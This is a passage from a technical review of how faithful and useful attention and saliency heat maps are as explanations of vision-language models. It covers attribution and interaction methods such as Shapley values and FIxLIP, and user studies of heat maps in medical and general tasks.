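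They also found that models contradict themselves, for instance by answering "yes" when asked whether two images are the same and again when asked whether they are different. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 5.0% of easy cases and 22.8% of hard ones, where the differences were smaller. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B contradicted itself less often in hard cases (11.4%) than in easy ones (19.0%).

### Evidence that the model encodes but does not use

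A heat map that highlights the right region does not show that the model holds the right information about it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) looked for that information directly in *Encoded but Unused*. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs, and examined the visual tokens when the answer was wrong.

Their method converts each visual token's vector at every layer into a ranking of the vocabulary. For a yellow car, it measures the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow". If "yellow" ranks 40th, "red" 100th, "green" 300th, "black" 900th and "blue" 25th, the score is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. A small classifier uses the scores from all layers to detect evidence of the colour, and a second classifier checks for evidence of the object itself. The visual tokens come before the question, so this evidence can only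 come from the image.

In 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, the classifiers found evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. Veikherman and colleagues call these utilization failures, because the model encoded the information it needed but did not use it.

Since classifiers make mistakes, they also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object to weaken the evidence and measured how often the classifiers then found none. If $M=1$ means that the classifiers find the evidence in the original image, $M_-=1$ that they find it in the noisy one, and $\mu$ is the true share of utilization failures, then

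$$\mu \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{P(M=0)}{P(M_-=0)}$$

where both probabilities refer to the model's errors. For LLaVA, the classifiers missed the evidence in 15.6% of the errors and, as the published bound implies, in about 69.3% after the noise. Suppose that they miss evidence at least 69.3% of the time when it is truly absent. The 15.6% of misses can then come from at most 15.6/69.3, or 22.5%, of errors without evidence. At least 77.5% are therefore utilization failures. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

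The bound depends on that assumption. If a model recognizes a banana but does not encode its colour, "yellow" may still rank high because bananas are usually yellow. Noise makes the banana itself harder to recognize, so the classifiers could find false evidence more often when only the colour is missing than when the whole object is noisy, which would make the bound too high. Veikherman and colleagues also gave the classifiers the object's location, while the models had to find it.

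They tested the diagnosis by increasing attention from the text to the object's region in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors with evidence and 12% of those without. In one example, the answer changed from "wood" to "glass". The difference between the two correction rates supports their account, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so lack of attention to the object is at most part of the problem.

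In the same study, attention from an object's name distinguished the object's region from the rest of the image almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 in LLaVA and 0.96 in Qwen. Attention was less accurate at identifying the correct colour, material or shape, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 0.87 to 0.97 for the vocabulary rankings. An attention map can therefore show where the car is much more reliably than it shows which colour the model has encoded for it.

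### A few heads that locate objects

Averaging attention over all heads mixes those that attend to the relevant object with those that attend to sinks or text. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Kang and others that found "localization heads", whose attention maps line up with the object named in the prompt. That study selected the heads by how concentrated their attention was, but did not test whether the model depended on them.

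Park and colleagues tested the effect of masking the attention heads that attend most to the right region. They asked models to give the coordinates of a box around a described object, and scored each head by its total attention from the output tokens to the object's region. They then masked the 20 heads with the highest scores, which made up 1.7 to 2.6% of all heads, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell to about 7%, compared with 86.0% when they masked 20 random heads. The model still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. Accuracy fell by a large amount in all eleven VLMs they tested.

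Masking the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B also lowered accuracy on other questions, from 74.8% to 51.0% for attributes such as colour and from 88.4% to 74.5% for counting. Masking random heads changed these figures by about a point or less. Park and colleagues found the heads more reliably by measuring attention from the output tokens than from the words of the prompt, which suggests that heat maps should likewise be computed from the answer tokens. Five to ten examples with boxes were enough to find nearly the same heads.

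These results include a random control, so they are much better evidence that some attention matters than the results of masking 30% of the image. They also agree with WISH, whose selected heads affected the answer far more than random ones. But a head that the model needs to locate the car may not indicate whether the model will name the right colour. If such a head attends to the wrong object, that is a reason to doubt the answer, but even if it attends to the right one, the model can still make the kind of error that Veikherman and colleagues found.

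### Saliency and the detection of hallucinations

Several studies nevertheless use attention to detect hallucinations, meaning words that the image does not support. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) measures the entropy of attention over the image for each object word. High entropy, meaning spread-out attention, indicates that the object is hallucinated. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) also uses the entropy of attention over the image.

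This seems to contradict Mann and colleagues, but they studied a different task and averaged attention over whole answers, many of which were just "yes" or "no". When a model writes "snowboard" in a description, the image should contain a snowboard for it to attend to, so a lack of focus is more informative. Even then, a model that mistakes a surfboard for a snowboard could produce a sharp map.

In *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that attention weights alone are an unreliable signal, so they compute saliency by multiplying the weights by their gradients. They find that hallucinations occur when the words a model has already written have low saliency for the next word. Their method rejects candidate words with low saliency and strengthens attention to the most recent words, which reduced hallucinations in several VLMs. Because this saliency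 belongs to earlier words, it would not appear in a heat map over the image. The result therefore supports using gradients to warn of hallucinations, but it does not support the usual heat maps.

*PAS* (2025) suggests the opposite. It adds up the attention from an object word to the text the model has already written, and treats a high total as a sign of hallucination. The two findings could both be right if hallucinated words attend heavily to earlier text but that attention has little effect on which word the model chooses. Comparing the two measures on the same words would show whether this is the case.

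*When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) computes gradients twice, once with the visual information intact and once with it zeroed in selected layers, then multiplies the difference by the attention weights. The resulting saliency, averaged over the words of the instruction, was weaker for hallucinated tokens than for faithful ones. This signal is also measured over text, but it depends on what the image contributes.

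Another detector, from *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026), checks the map by changing the image. It finds the consecutive layers between which attention over the image changes most, and masks the regions that receive high attention at that point. It then measures how far the probability of the same word falls. A large drop suggests that the word depended on those regions, while a small drop suggests that the model relied on its knowledge of language. A word that comes from misreading a visible object would still pass this check, because masking the object would also lower the word's probability.

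## What one map cannot show about words and image acting together

Most of the experiments so far change the image and leave the question unchanged. But an answer also depends on the words, and often on a word and a region together. To answer "What colour is the car?", the model needs the word "car" to pick out the right part of the image. A heat map gives each region one number, which doesn't show whether the region mattered by itself or only together with a word.

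### Different models with the same scores

Suppose only one word and one image region matter to an answer. In model A, the answer's score is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. In model B, each adds 0.5 to the score, whether or not the other is present.

Shapley values are a common way to divide such a score among the parts of an input. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its players. One adds the parts in every possible order, records how much the score rises when a given part arrives, and averages the rises. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in $S$ are present, the value of part $j$ is

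$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big)$$

In model A, the region adds 0 if it comes before the word and 1 if it comes after, so its value is the average, 0.5. In model B, it adds 0.5 either way. The word's value is also 0.5 in both models, so the two models have identical values even though only model A combines the word with the region.

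The interaction between word $w$ and region $r$ separates the two models. It is the part of the joint score that the separate effects do not explain:

$$I = v(\{w,r\})-v(\{w\})-v(\{r\})+v(\varnothing)$$

The table adds two more models for comparison.

| Model | Score with neither | Word only | Region only | Both | Region's Shapley value | Drop when the region is hidden | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
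| A: needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B: each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| D: needs only the region | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values cannot distinguish models A, B and C. Occlusion distinguishes those three but gives the region the same score in A and D, even though D ignores the word. A negative interaction, as in C, indicates redundancy, as with the two cats earlier.

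### Word-region scores for CLIP

Researchers have worked out interaction scores in detail for CLIP and similar models. These models measure how well an image and a caption match. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another does the same for the caption, and the match score is high if the two vectors point in the same direction. CLIP does not generate text, although many VLMs contain an image encoder of this kind.

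Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, start from the same difference of four scores. A black image $r_a$ stands for the missing image $a$, and a row of padding tokens $r_b$ for the missing caption $b$:

$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

They then divide this quantity among all pairs of a patch and a word. For each encoder, they move from the uninformative input to the real one in 50 small steps and use gradients to work out how much each patch or word contributes to each number in the output vector. If $u_p$ is the contribution of patch $p$ and $w_t$ that of word $t$, the score of the pair is

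$$A_{pt}=u_p\cdot w_t$$

Suppose the vectors have two entries. A patch showing a dog contributes (0.6, 0.1), a patch of grass (0.1, 0.5) and the word "dog" (0.8, 0). The word's score is 0.48 with the dog patch and 0.08 with the grass. Scoring one word against every patch gives a heat map for that word, and scoring one region against every word shows which words match it. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses this method for its heat maps.

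The pair scores add up to the four-score difference, apart from a small numerical error. But Moeller and colleagues compute these scores from the second-to-last layer of each encoder, so a patch's score may partly reflect other patches.

They tested the scores on an OpenAI CLIP model and COCO photographs. For an object named in the caption, the hottest patch fell inside the object's box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best earlier method. They also removed patches in order of their scores while keeping the caption intact. The area under the curve (lower is better) was 16.33, compared with 20.47 for a random order and between 20.25 and 23.97 for the earlier methods. The earlier methods therefore ranged from slightly better than random to worse. When they removed words instead of patches, one earlier method, InteractionLIME, did about as well as theirs.

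Another test replaces an object in the caption with a different but plausible one, which avoids blanked-out inputs. The new word scored lower than the original word against the original object's box in 95.2% of the COCO cases and 74.1% of those from a second dataset, whose captions came from a template. This is good evidence that the scores respond to how well a word matches a region.

Moeller and colleagues also tested photographs containing two different objects, both named in the caption. An object's score with its own name was positive in 97.1% of cases, while its score with the other object's name was negative in 65.6%. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the dog's patches might score positively with the word "dog" and negatively with the word "cat". A single map for the whole caption adds these scores together, so the dog could look unimportant.

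The method often failed to locate objects in scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where the same things usually appear together. Such scenes made up about half of the worst cases for each of three models. Moeller and colleagues attribute these failures to the models, which may not have learned to tell such objects apart. If so, a map that spreads beyond the object may accurately reflect how the model works.

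### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP, which hides random sets of patches and words and fits a simple formula to the model's scores. If $M$ is the set of visible parts, the formula is

$$\hat v(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

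Here $e_i$ is the effect of one part and $e_{ij}$ is what a pair adds when both parts are visible. FIxLIP chooses the values that minimize the average squared error between the formula and the model's scores. It gives 0 to the word, 0 to the region and 1 to the pair for model A, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for model B. Unlike the method of Moeller and colleagues, it includes the effects of single parts and of pairs within the image or within the caption.

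Each part stays visible with probability $p$. A $p$ of 0.7 keeps most of the input visible, so the altered images are less unusual inputs for the model. The fitted pair values are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after another measure from game theory. To get an ordinary heat map, one multiplies the sum of each part's pair values by $p$ and adds the result to its $e_i$. With $p=0.5$, the region then gets 0.5 in both model A and model B, so the heat map again fails to show the difference between them.

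Baniecki and colleagues tested whether a method connects words with the right regions. They combined four pictures, for example of a goldfish, a husky, a pizza and a tractor, into one image and named one to four of them in the text. Each name should interact positively with its own picture and negatively with the others. The table shows the share of the total interaction that had the right sign, averaged over 500 images. Random scores get 0.25.

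| Method | 1 object named | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy propagation | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Methods that give each part a single score do worse as the text names more objects. This is expected, because a map that marks all four pictures is right about only one of them for any given name.

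The method of Moeller and colleagues did best when the text named several objects. In deletion and insertion tests on 1,000 COCO images with captions, it did poorly and FIxLIP did best. Baniecki and colleagues think the method did poorly because it leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the image or caption. FIxLIP also has an advantage in these tests because it is fitted to partly hidden inputs. The 1,000 examples were the ones the CLIP models had scored as the best matches, so the results may not hold for poor matches.

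For a photograph of parking meters, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the printed word "dollar". An ordinary map could mark both the word and the patch but would not show that the model had matched them.

This detail takes a lot of computation. For a CLIP model that divides an image into 196 patches, a 30-token caption gives 25,425 pairs, and each explanation used about 2.1 million scores. This is feasible because CLIP encodes images and text separately, so encoding 1,000 altered images and 1,000 altered captions takes 2,000 runs but gives a million combinations. Even so, the experiments used 16 A100 GPUs for about 16 days, while an ordinary map takes about a second. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) has since applied FIxLIP to a medical model.

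Measuring the effects of pairs is not always enough. The question "Is the cat to the left of the dog?" involves two image regions and at least one word, and their joint effect may not equal the sum of the pair effects.

### From matching to generated answers

The derivation by Moeller and colleagues does not apply to a VLM that generates text, because it requires encoders that process the image and the words separately, and a generative VLM's layers mix the two.

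FIxLIP's fitting procedure needs only a score for each altered input, and the probability of a fixed answer could be that score. But every combination of an altered image and an altered question would then need its own run. At the speed of Qwen3-VL-4B in *AnswerMap*, the 2.1 million runs for one answer would take about 16 hours.

Testing whether one word and one region interact takes only four runs: with both, without the region, without the word, and without either. The resulting score means little unless one knows the scale. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. Measured in probabilities, the interaction is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1. With log probabilities, which many tests of VLMs use, it is zero, because each part doubles the probability whether or not the other is present. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical question,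 so replacing it with another word, as Moeller and colleagues did, is probably better.

### How much of an answer comes from the image

A heat map usually doesn't show whether the image supplied most of the answer or almost none of it, because the software stretches the scores to fill the colour scale. Three regions with scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 become 1, 0.33 and 0, and so do three regions with scores of 0.004, 0.002 and 0.001.

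Baniecki and colleagues give an example with a photograph of an elephant and a bird. When they scaled the colours separately for image and caption, the word "elephant" and the patch with the bird both appeared at full strength. On a shared scale, the word scored higher than the patch.

The log-likelihood ratio that Xing and colleagues used to select words shows how much each word of an answer depends on the image, but it does not compare the image with the question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, make that comparison with Shapley values. They compute a value for every text token and image patch, and define the text's share as

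$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

They use the model's output instead of its accuracy because a model can rely on the image and still misread it. Its answer is then wrong with or without the image, so a test based on accuracy would suggest that the image made no difference. Computing exact Shapley values would take too many runs, so they estimate the values from a random sample of masks.

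For COCO photographs with their correct captions, the text share was 50.3% for CLIP, 35.5% for LXMERT and 56.6 to 64.1% for four versions of ALBEF, another model that can match images with text. LXMERT therefore favoured the image, ALBEF favoured the text, and CLIP used both about equally.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the measure to four generative VLMs with 7 billion parameters each. They computed the values for each generated token, put them on a common scale and averaged them. The table gives the text share for 100 VQA questions and for the explanations the models wrote when asked to justify their answers.

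| Model | Text share, answer (%) | Text share, explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 97 | 69 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 89 | 84 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 |

On the other tasks, the text share for answers was also between 84% and 97%. The image mattered more to the explanations than to the answers, so an explanation that describes the image in detail is weak evidence that the model based its answer on the image.

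The image can be essential to an answer even when the text share is 90%. Suppose an answer's score is 1 if one image region and nine words of the question are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each of the ten parts gets a Shapley value of 0.1, so the text share is 90%, although hiding the region would reduce the score to 0. Dividing the region into nine patches, all of them necessary, would lower the text share to 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank choose the patch size so that image and text have similar numbers of parts, but the evidence may lie in only one or two patches. Comparisons between models, or between answers and explanations, are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

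Removing a whole input avoids having to decide how to divide it into parts. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the plot summaries and posters of 300 films and asked for the genres. In 25.5% of cases, the summary alone gave the same answer as both inputs together, while the poster alone did not. In 38%, neither input alone gave that answer.

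This suggests that current models often use both inputs, but the 38% does not measure interaction between them. If the summary suggests "drama", the poster suggests "horror" and the model lists both, it has only added the two contributions together, as model B does. Some answers may also have changed just because the prompt changed. On a set of network-flow problems whose text and picture held the same information, neither input alone reproduced the joint answer in 10.9% of cases.

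Asking the models cannot replace the test. Only 14.3% of their own accounts of the film questions implied that both inputs were needed.

### Limits of complete and linear scores

Even when words and image do not interact, a region's score may not show how the model would respond to a change in that region. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Both properties hold for SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, and for integrated gradients, which Moeller and colleagues extended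 to pairs.

Suppose someone wants to know how the output responds when one feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, varies within a certain range around its present value. The main theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can take any value in that range, and the baseline includes values outside it.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this.

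Under these assumptions, no rule based only on the scores can be guaranteed to distinguish two behaviours within the range better than random guessing.

For example, suppose a model has one feature, whose present value is 1 and baseline value is 0. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at $f(1)-f(0)$. If the model's output is 1 everywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 and 0 at the baseline, the score is 1, even though small changes to the feature have no effect. Another model's output could rise steeply between 0.8 and 1.2 but be the same at 0 as at 1. The score would then be 0, even though small changes to the feature would change the output a lot.

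The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing for networks trained on real data. On images, simpler methods such as plain gradients did no better. These experiments changed single pixels by up to a tenth of their range, so they do not show how well the scores predict the effect of hiding a whole region.

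Despite the theorem, a plain gradient does reveal whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change, and scores are reliable for some simple models, such as linear ones. Most importantly, one can still change the feature and run the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the question is precise.

The theorem does not apply when we ask what happens if the baseline itself replaces a region, because the baseline then lies within the range of interest. Even then, Shapley values don't give the answer. The region's Shapley value is 0.5 in both model A and model B, but hiding the region lowers the score by 1 in A and by 0.5 in B. Running the model once with the region hidden gives the answer directly.

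Methods that are not complete, such as attention rollout and Grad-CAM, also fall outside the theorem, but that does not make them reliable.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It also shows that scoring groups of features instead of single features can overcome this limit. A word and an image region could form such a group and share one score for their joint effect, but a method would first have to identify which words and regions belong together.

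## Whether heat maps help people predict a model

A faithful heat map can still be useless to the person looking at it, for example because it is too hard to read. Usefulness is therefore a third standard, alongside faithfulness and agreement with human attention. One way to test it is to ask people to predict a model's answers or when it will fail. If heat maps help people understand the model, their predictions should improve.

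### Explanations compared with practice

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) ran this test with the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, one of the models that Das and colleagues had compared with human attention. People saw an image and a question. In one task they guessed whether the model would answer correctly, and in the other they guessed its answer.

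The study used seven questions, such as "Is it raining?" and "What color is the umbrella?", with 100 images for each. Each worker on Mechanical Turk received one question and its 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. The 280 workers gave 28,000 responses. Some workers learned after every practice guess whether the model had been right or what it had answered.

| Task | Same guess every time (%) | People without feedback (%) | People after practice with feedback (%) |
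|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model be right? | 58.3 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| What will it answer? | 31.4 | 21.3 | 51.1 |

The first column gives the accuracy of always guessing "right" in the first task and always guessing the model's most common answer to the question in the second. Feedback raised accuracy by 13 points in one task and 30 in the other. From only 50 examples, people learned that the model answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" and that it is bad at counting.

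Other workers also saw an explanation, which was either the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), its attention maps over the image and the question, or a Grad-CAM map. None of these made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The 280 workers were split across at least a dozen combinations of task and condition, an average of at most about 23 workers each. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as that of feedback.

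The maps did contain some information about the model's failures. A small neural network given the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted failures with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and general features of the image. But these networks had been trained on two thirds of a large dataset. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

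Many of the model's habits also had little to do with which parts of the image it attended to. It often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, and a heat map can't display this habit. In the second task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues paired questions with random images, so workers often had to predict the model's answer about something that wasn't in the picture, such as the colour of an umbrella, and no heat map could mark the missing object.

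### Belief in wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers in 19 studies of 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with a heat map for the classifier's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to use the map. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For photographs from ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

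Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, their study had no group without maps, because with the class names hidden such a group would have had nothing to judge. The maps may therefore have added nothing to a general tendency to say "correct". People's confidence was also almost unrelated to how well the map fitted the object, so well-placed maps were apparently not what convinced them.

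In a second task, participants saw maps for four possible predictions and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For birds, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. When asked to pick the classifier's prediction instead, they succeeded 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. So the maps helped people work out what the classifier had chosen, even when they could not tell that the choice was wrong.

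Participants still valued explanations. Across all the methods tested, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate, with the higher figure for high-risk uses.

### How a plausible map can mislead

Suppose again that a VLM answers "clay" because of a tournament banner, while its heat map marks the ground. A user who would also judge the court by its surface will find the map plausible, conclude that the model does the same, and expect it to be right about a clay court with no banner. Zhu and colleagues describe plausibility as crucial for building users' trust, but here the trust would be misplaced.

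A plausible map is evidence of a correct answer only if such maps are more common with correct answers than with wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and its map looks plausible for 80% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones. After seeing a plausible map, the probability that the answer is correct should be

$$\frac{0.75\times0.8}{0.75\times0.8+0.25\times0.7}\approx 0.77$$

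The map should therefore raise a user's confidence by only two points. If it looked plausible equally often for correct and wrong answers, it should not raise confidence at all.

People can overreact to agreement of this kind. In an experiment without heat maps, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants could see the system's separate conclusion from each source. These participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the advice was right 75% of the time either way. Seeing the conclusions disagree did not change their decisions.

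Even a map that passes a simple faithfulness check can mislead. *Attention Without Grounding* reports that LLaVA-RAD, a VLM for chest X-rays, gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image. Its attention correlated positively with the effect of hiding patches, but hiding patches had almost no effect anywhere. Any heat map over the X-ray would suggest the model had relied on the image.

### When an odd map reveals a shortcut

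A heat map that looks wrong can be more useful than one that looks right. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on photographs chosen so that it learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. A faithful map for this classifier looks odd because it marks the background instead of the animal, but it shows what is wrong with the classifier.

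Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted its output for seven new photographs without maps, and repeated the procedure twice. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so recognizing the animals did not help. In the second round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for those who had seen only its predictions. A control group saw maps of whatever stood out in the photograph, computed without the classifier, and scored 61.0%. The benefit therefore came from what the Grad-CAM maps showed about the classifier and not just from having something extra to look at.

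Colin and colleagues measure usefulness by dividing people's accuracy with maps by their accuracy without them:

$$\text{Utility}=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction of the model after training with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction of the model after training without maps})}$$

For Grad-CAM, this ratio averaged 1.34 over the three rounds. Grad-CAM's success here doesn't contradict its failure in the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, because the husky classifier followed one simple rule that a map can show.

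They ran two more experiments with other classifiers, for about 1,150 participants in all. In one, the classifier distinguished two plant families by leaf details such as veins and edges. Maps from plain gradients raised participants' accuracy in the second round from 76.8% to 88.7%, although the same method had been among the least useful for the huskies. Grad-CAM did not help significantly with the leaves, perhaps because its maps are too coarse to show veins. In the other, people had to predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six methods helped.

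Colin and colleagues think the maps failed to help with the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier used, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, people can't tell from a hot patch on an ear whether the classifier used the ear's shape, size or colour. The study supports this explanation with its finding that maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked alike. But there were only three tasks, so other differences between the tasks could also explain that finding.

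Across methods and tasks, deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness, and some of the methods with the best scores helped people least. Faithfulness may still matter, because the deletion test has problems and a faithful map may be too complicated for people to learn from. In the husky task, the methods with the simplest maps were the most useful.

### Doctors and patients

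Studies with medical images mostly measure whether people make better decisions, not whether they can predict the model. But a doctor who can tell when a model is wrong should also make better decisions with its help.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) used a small VLM that suggests a finding in a chest X-ray and explains it in words. They showed 80 X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students, who judged whether the suggested finding was present. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The suggestion was correct 70% of the time. Three radiologists also rated how clinically correct each explanation was, which for a map is close to how plausible it looks to an expert.

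Averaged over all cases, none of the explanations made a significant difference. But participants were 4.9 points less accurate with maps than with no explanation when a wrong suggestion came with a highly rated map, or a correct one with a poorly rated map. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and highly rated explanations led participants to agree. In another, poor explanations helped them notice that the suggestion was wrong. This is better evidence than *HIVE* that plausible maps can mislead, because the study also tested participants without explanations and separated good maps from bad ones.

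Text explanations were more persuasive than heat maps. When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with maps. Yet on average, they ranked text as the best kind of explanation and maps as the worst.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 623 people without medical training, who judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs and saw predictions from an image classifier that was right on 10 of them. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the prediction.

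| Shown to the participant | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text written by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Adding the heat map changed either figure by less than a point. Most of the effect, good and bad, came from the prediction itself. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which summarizes the published version, reports that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction.

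*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them about heat maps and related methods. Clinicians often said that they trusted and understood the maps, but the better-controlled studies mostly found no gain in accuracy. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and saliency maps. Of the decisions they changed because of the maps, 31% got worse. In another study, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they saw heat maps during routine work.

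One recent experiment found a large benefit from heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and finally with both advice and Grad-CAM heat maps. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the advice by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before making their own judgement, they followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

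The readings with maps always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement, even though the readings were at least a month apart. The way the researchers created the errors may matter more. If the maps still showed how the model had reached its original advice, they could expose the altered advice by contradicting it. When a model makes a real mistake, its map explains that mistake and may make it look reasonable. In a larger experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss that experiment separately because researchers had designed its explanations by hand.

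### The missing experiment with current VLMs

No study up to late 2026 appears to have tested whether heat maps help people predict the answers or failures of a current general-purpose VLM. The experiments above tested heat maps for classifiers, a question-answering model from 2016, or the image classifier inside a small medical VLM. Their results may not carry over to models that write long answers, where a user might have to read a separate map for every important word.

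Recent studies of VLMs ask people to do something other than predict the model. In *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026), five clinicians compared pairs of attention maps for 20 cases and chose the one that looked more "clinically reasonable and trustworthy", which measures only plausibility. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) asked people to judge whether a VLM's answers were correct, but they could not see the image, and the explanations were text rather than heat maps. For charts, Hutchinson and colleagues evaluated their maps with a deletion test.

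Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, came closest to testing whether heat maps help people predict a model. Their model answers questions about documents. It first produces a heat map of relevant passages, then draws a box around the answer and reads the answer from the box alone. In a test, 17 participants could reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones and recover correct answers from the explanations.

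The box probably contributes more to this result than the heat map does. The final step receives nothing from outside the box, so a user who sees the wrong line of an invoice inside it can tell that the answer is wrong. On average, the box covered 70% of the true answer region when the model was right and 13% when it was wrong. The restriction may also reduce accuracy. On one large dataset, the model answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for an ordinary model, although the ordinary model also divided each page into eight times as many patches.

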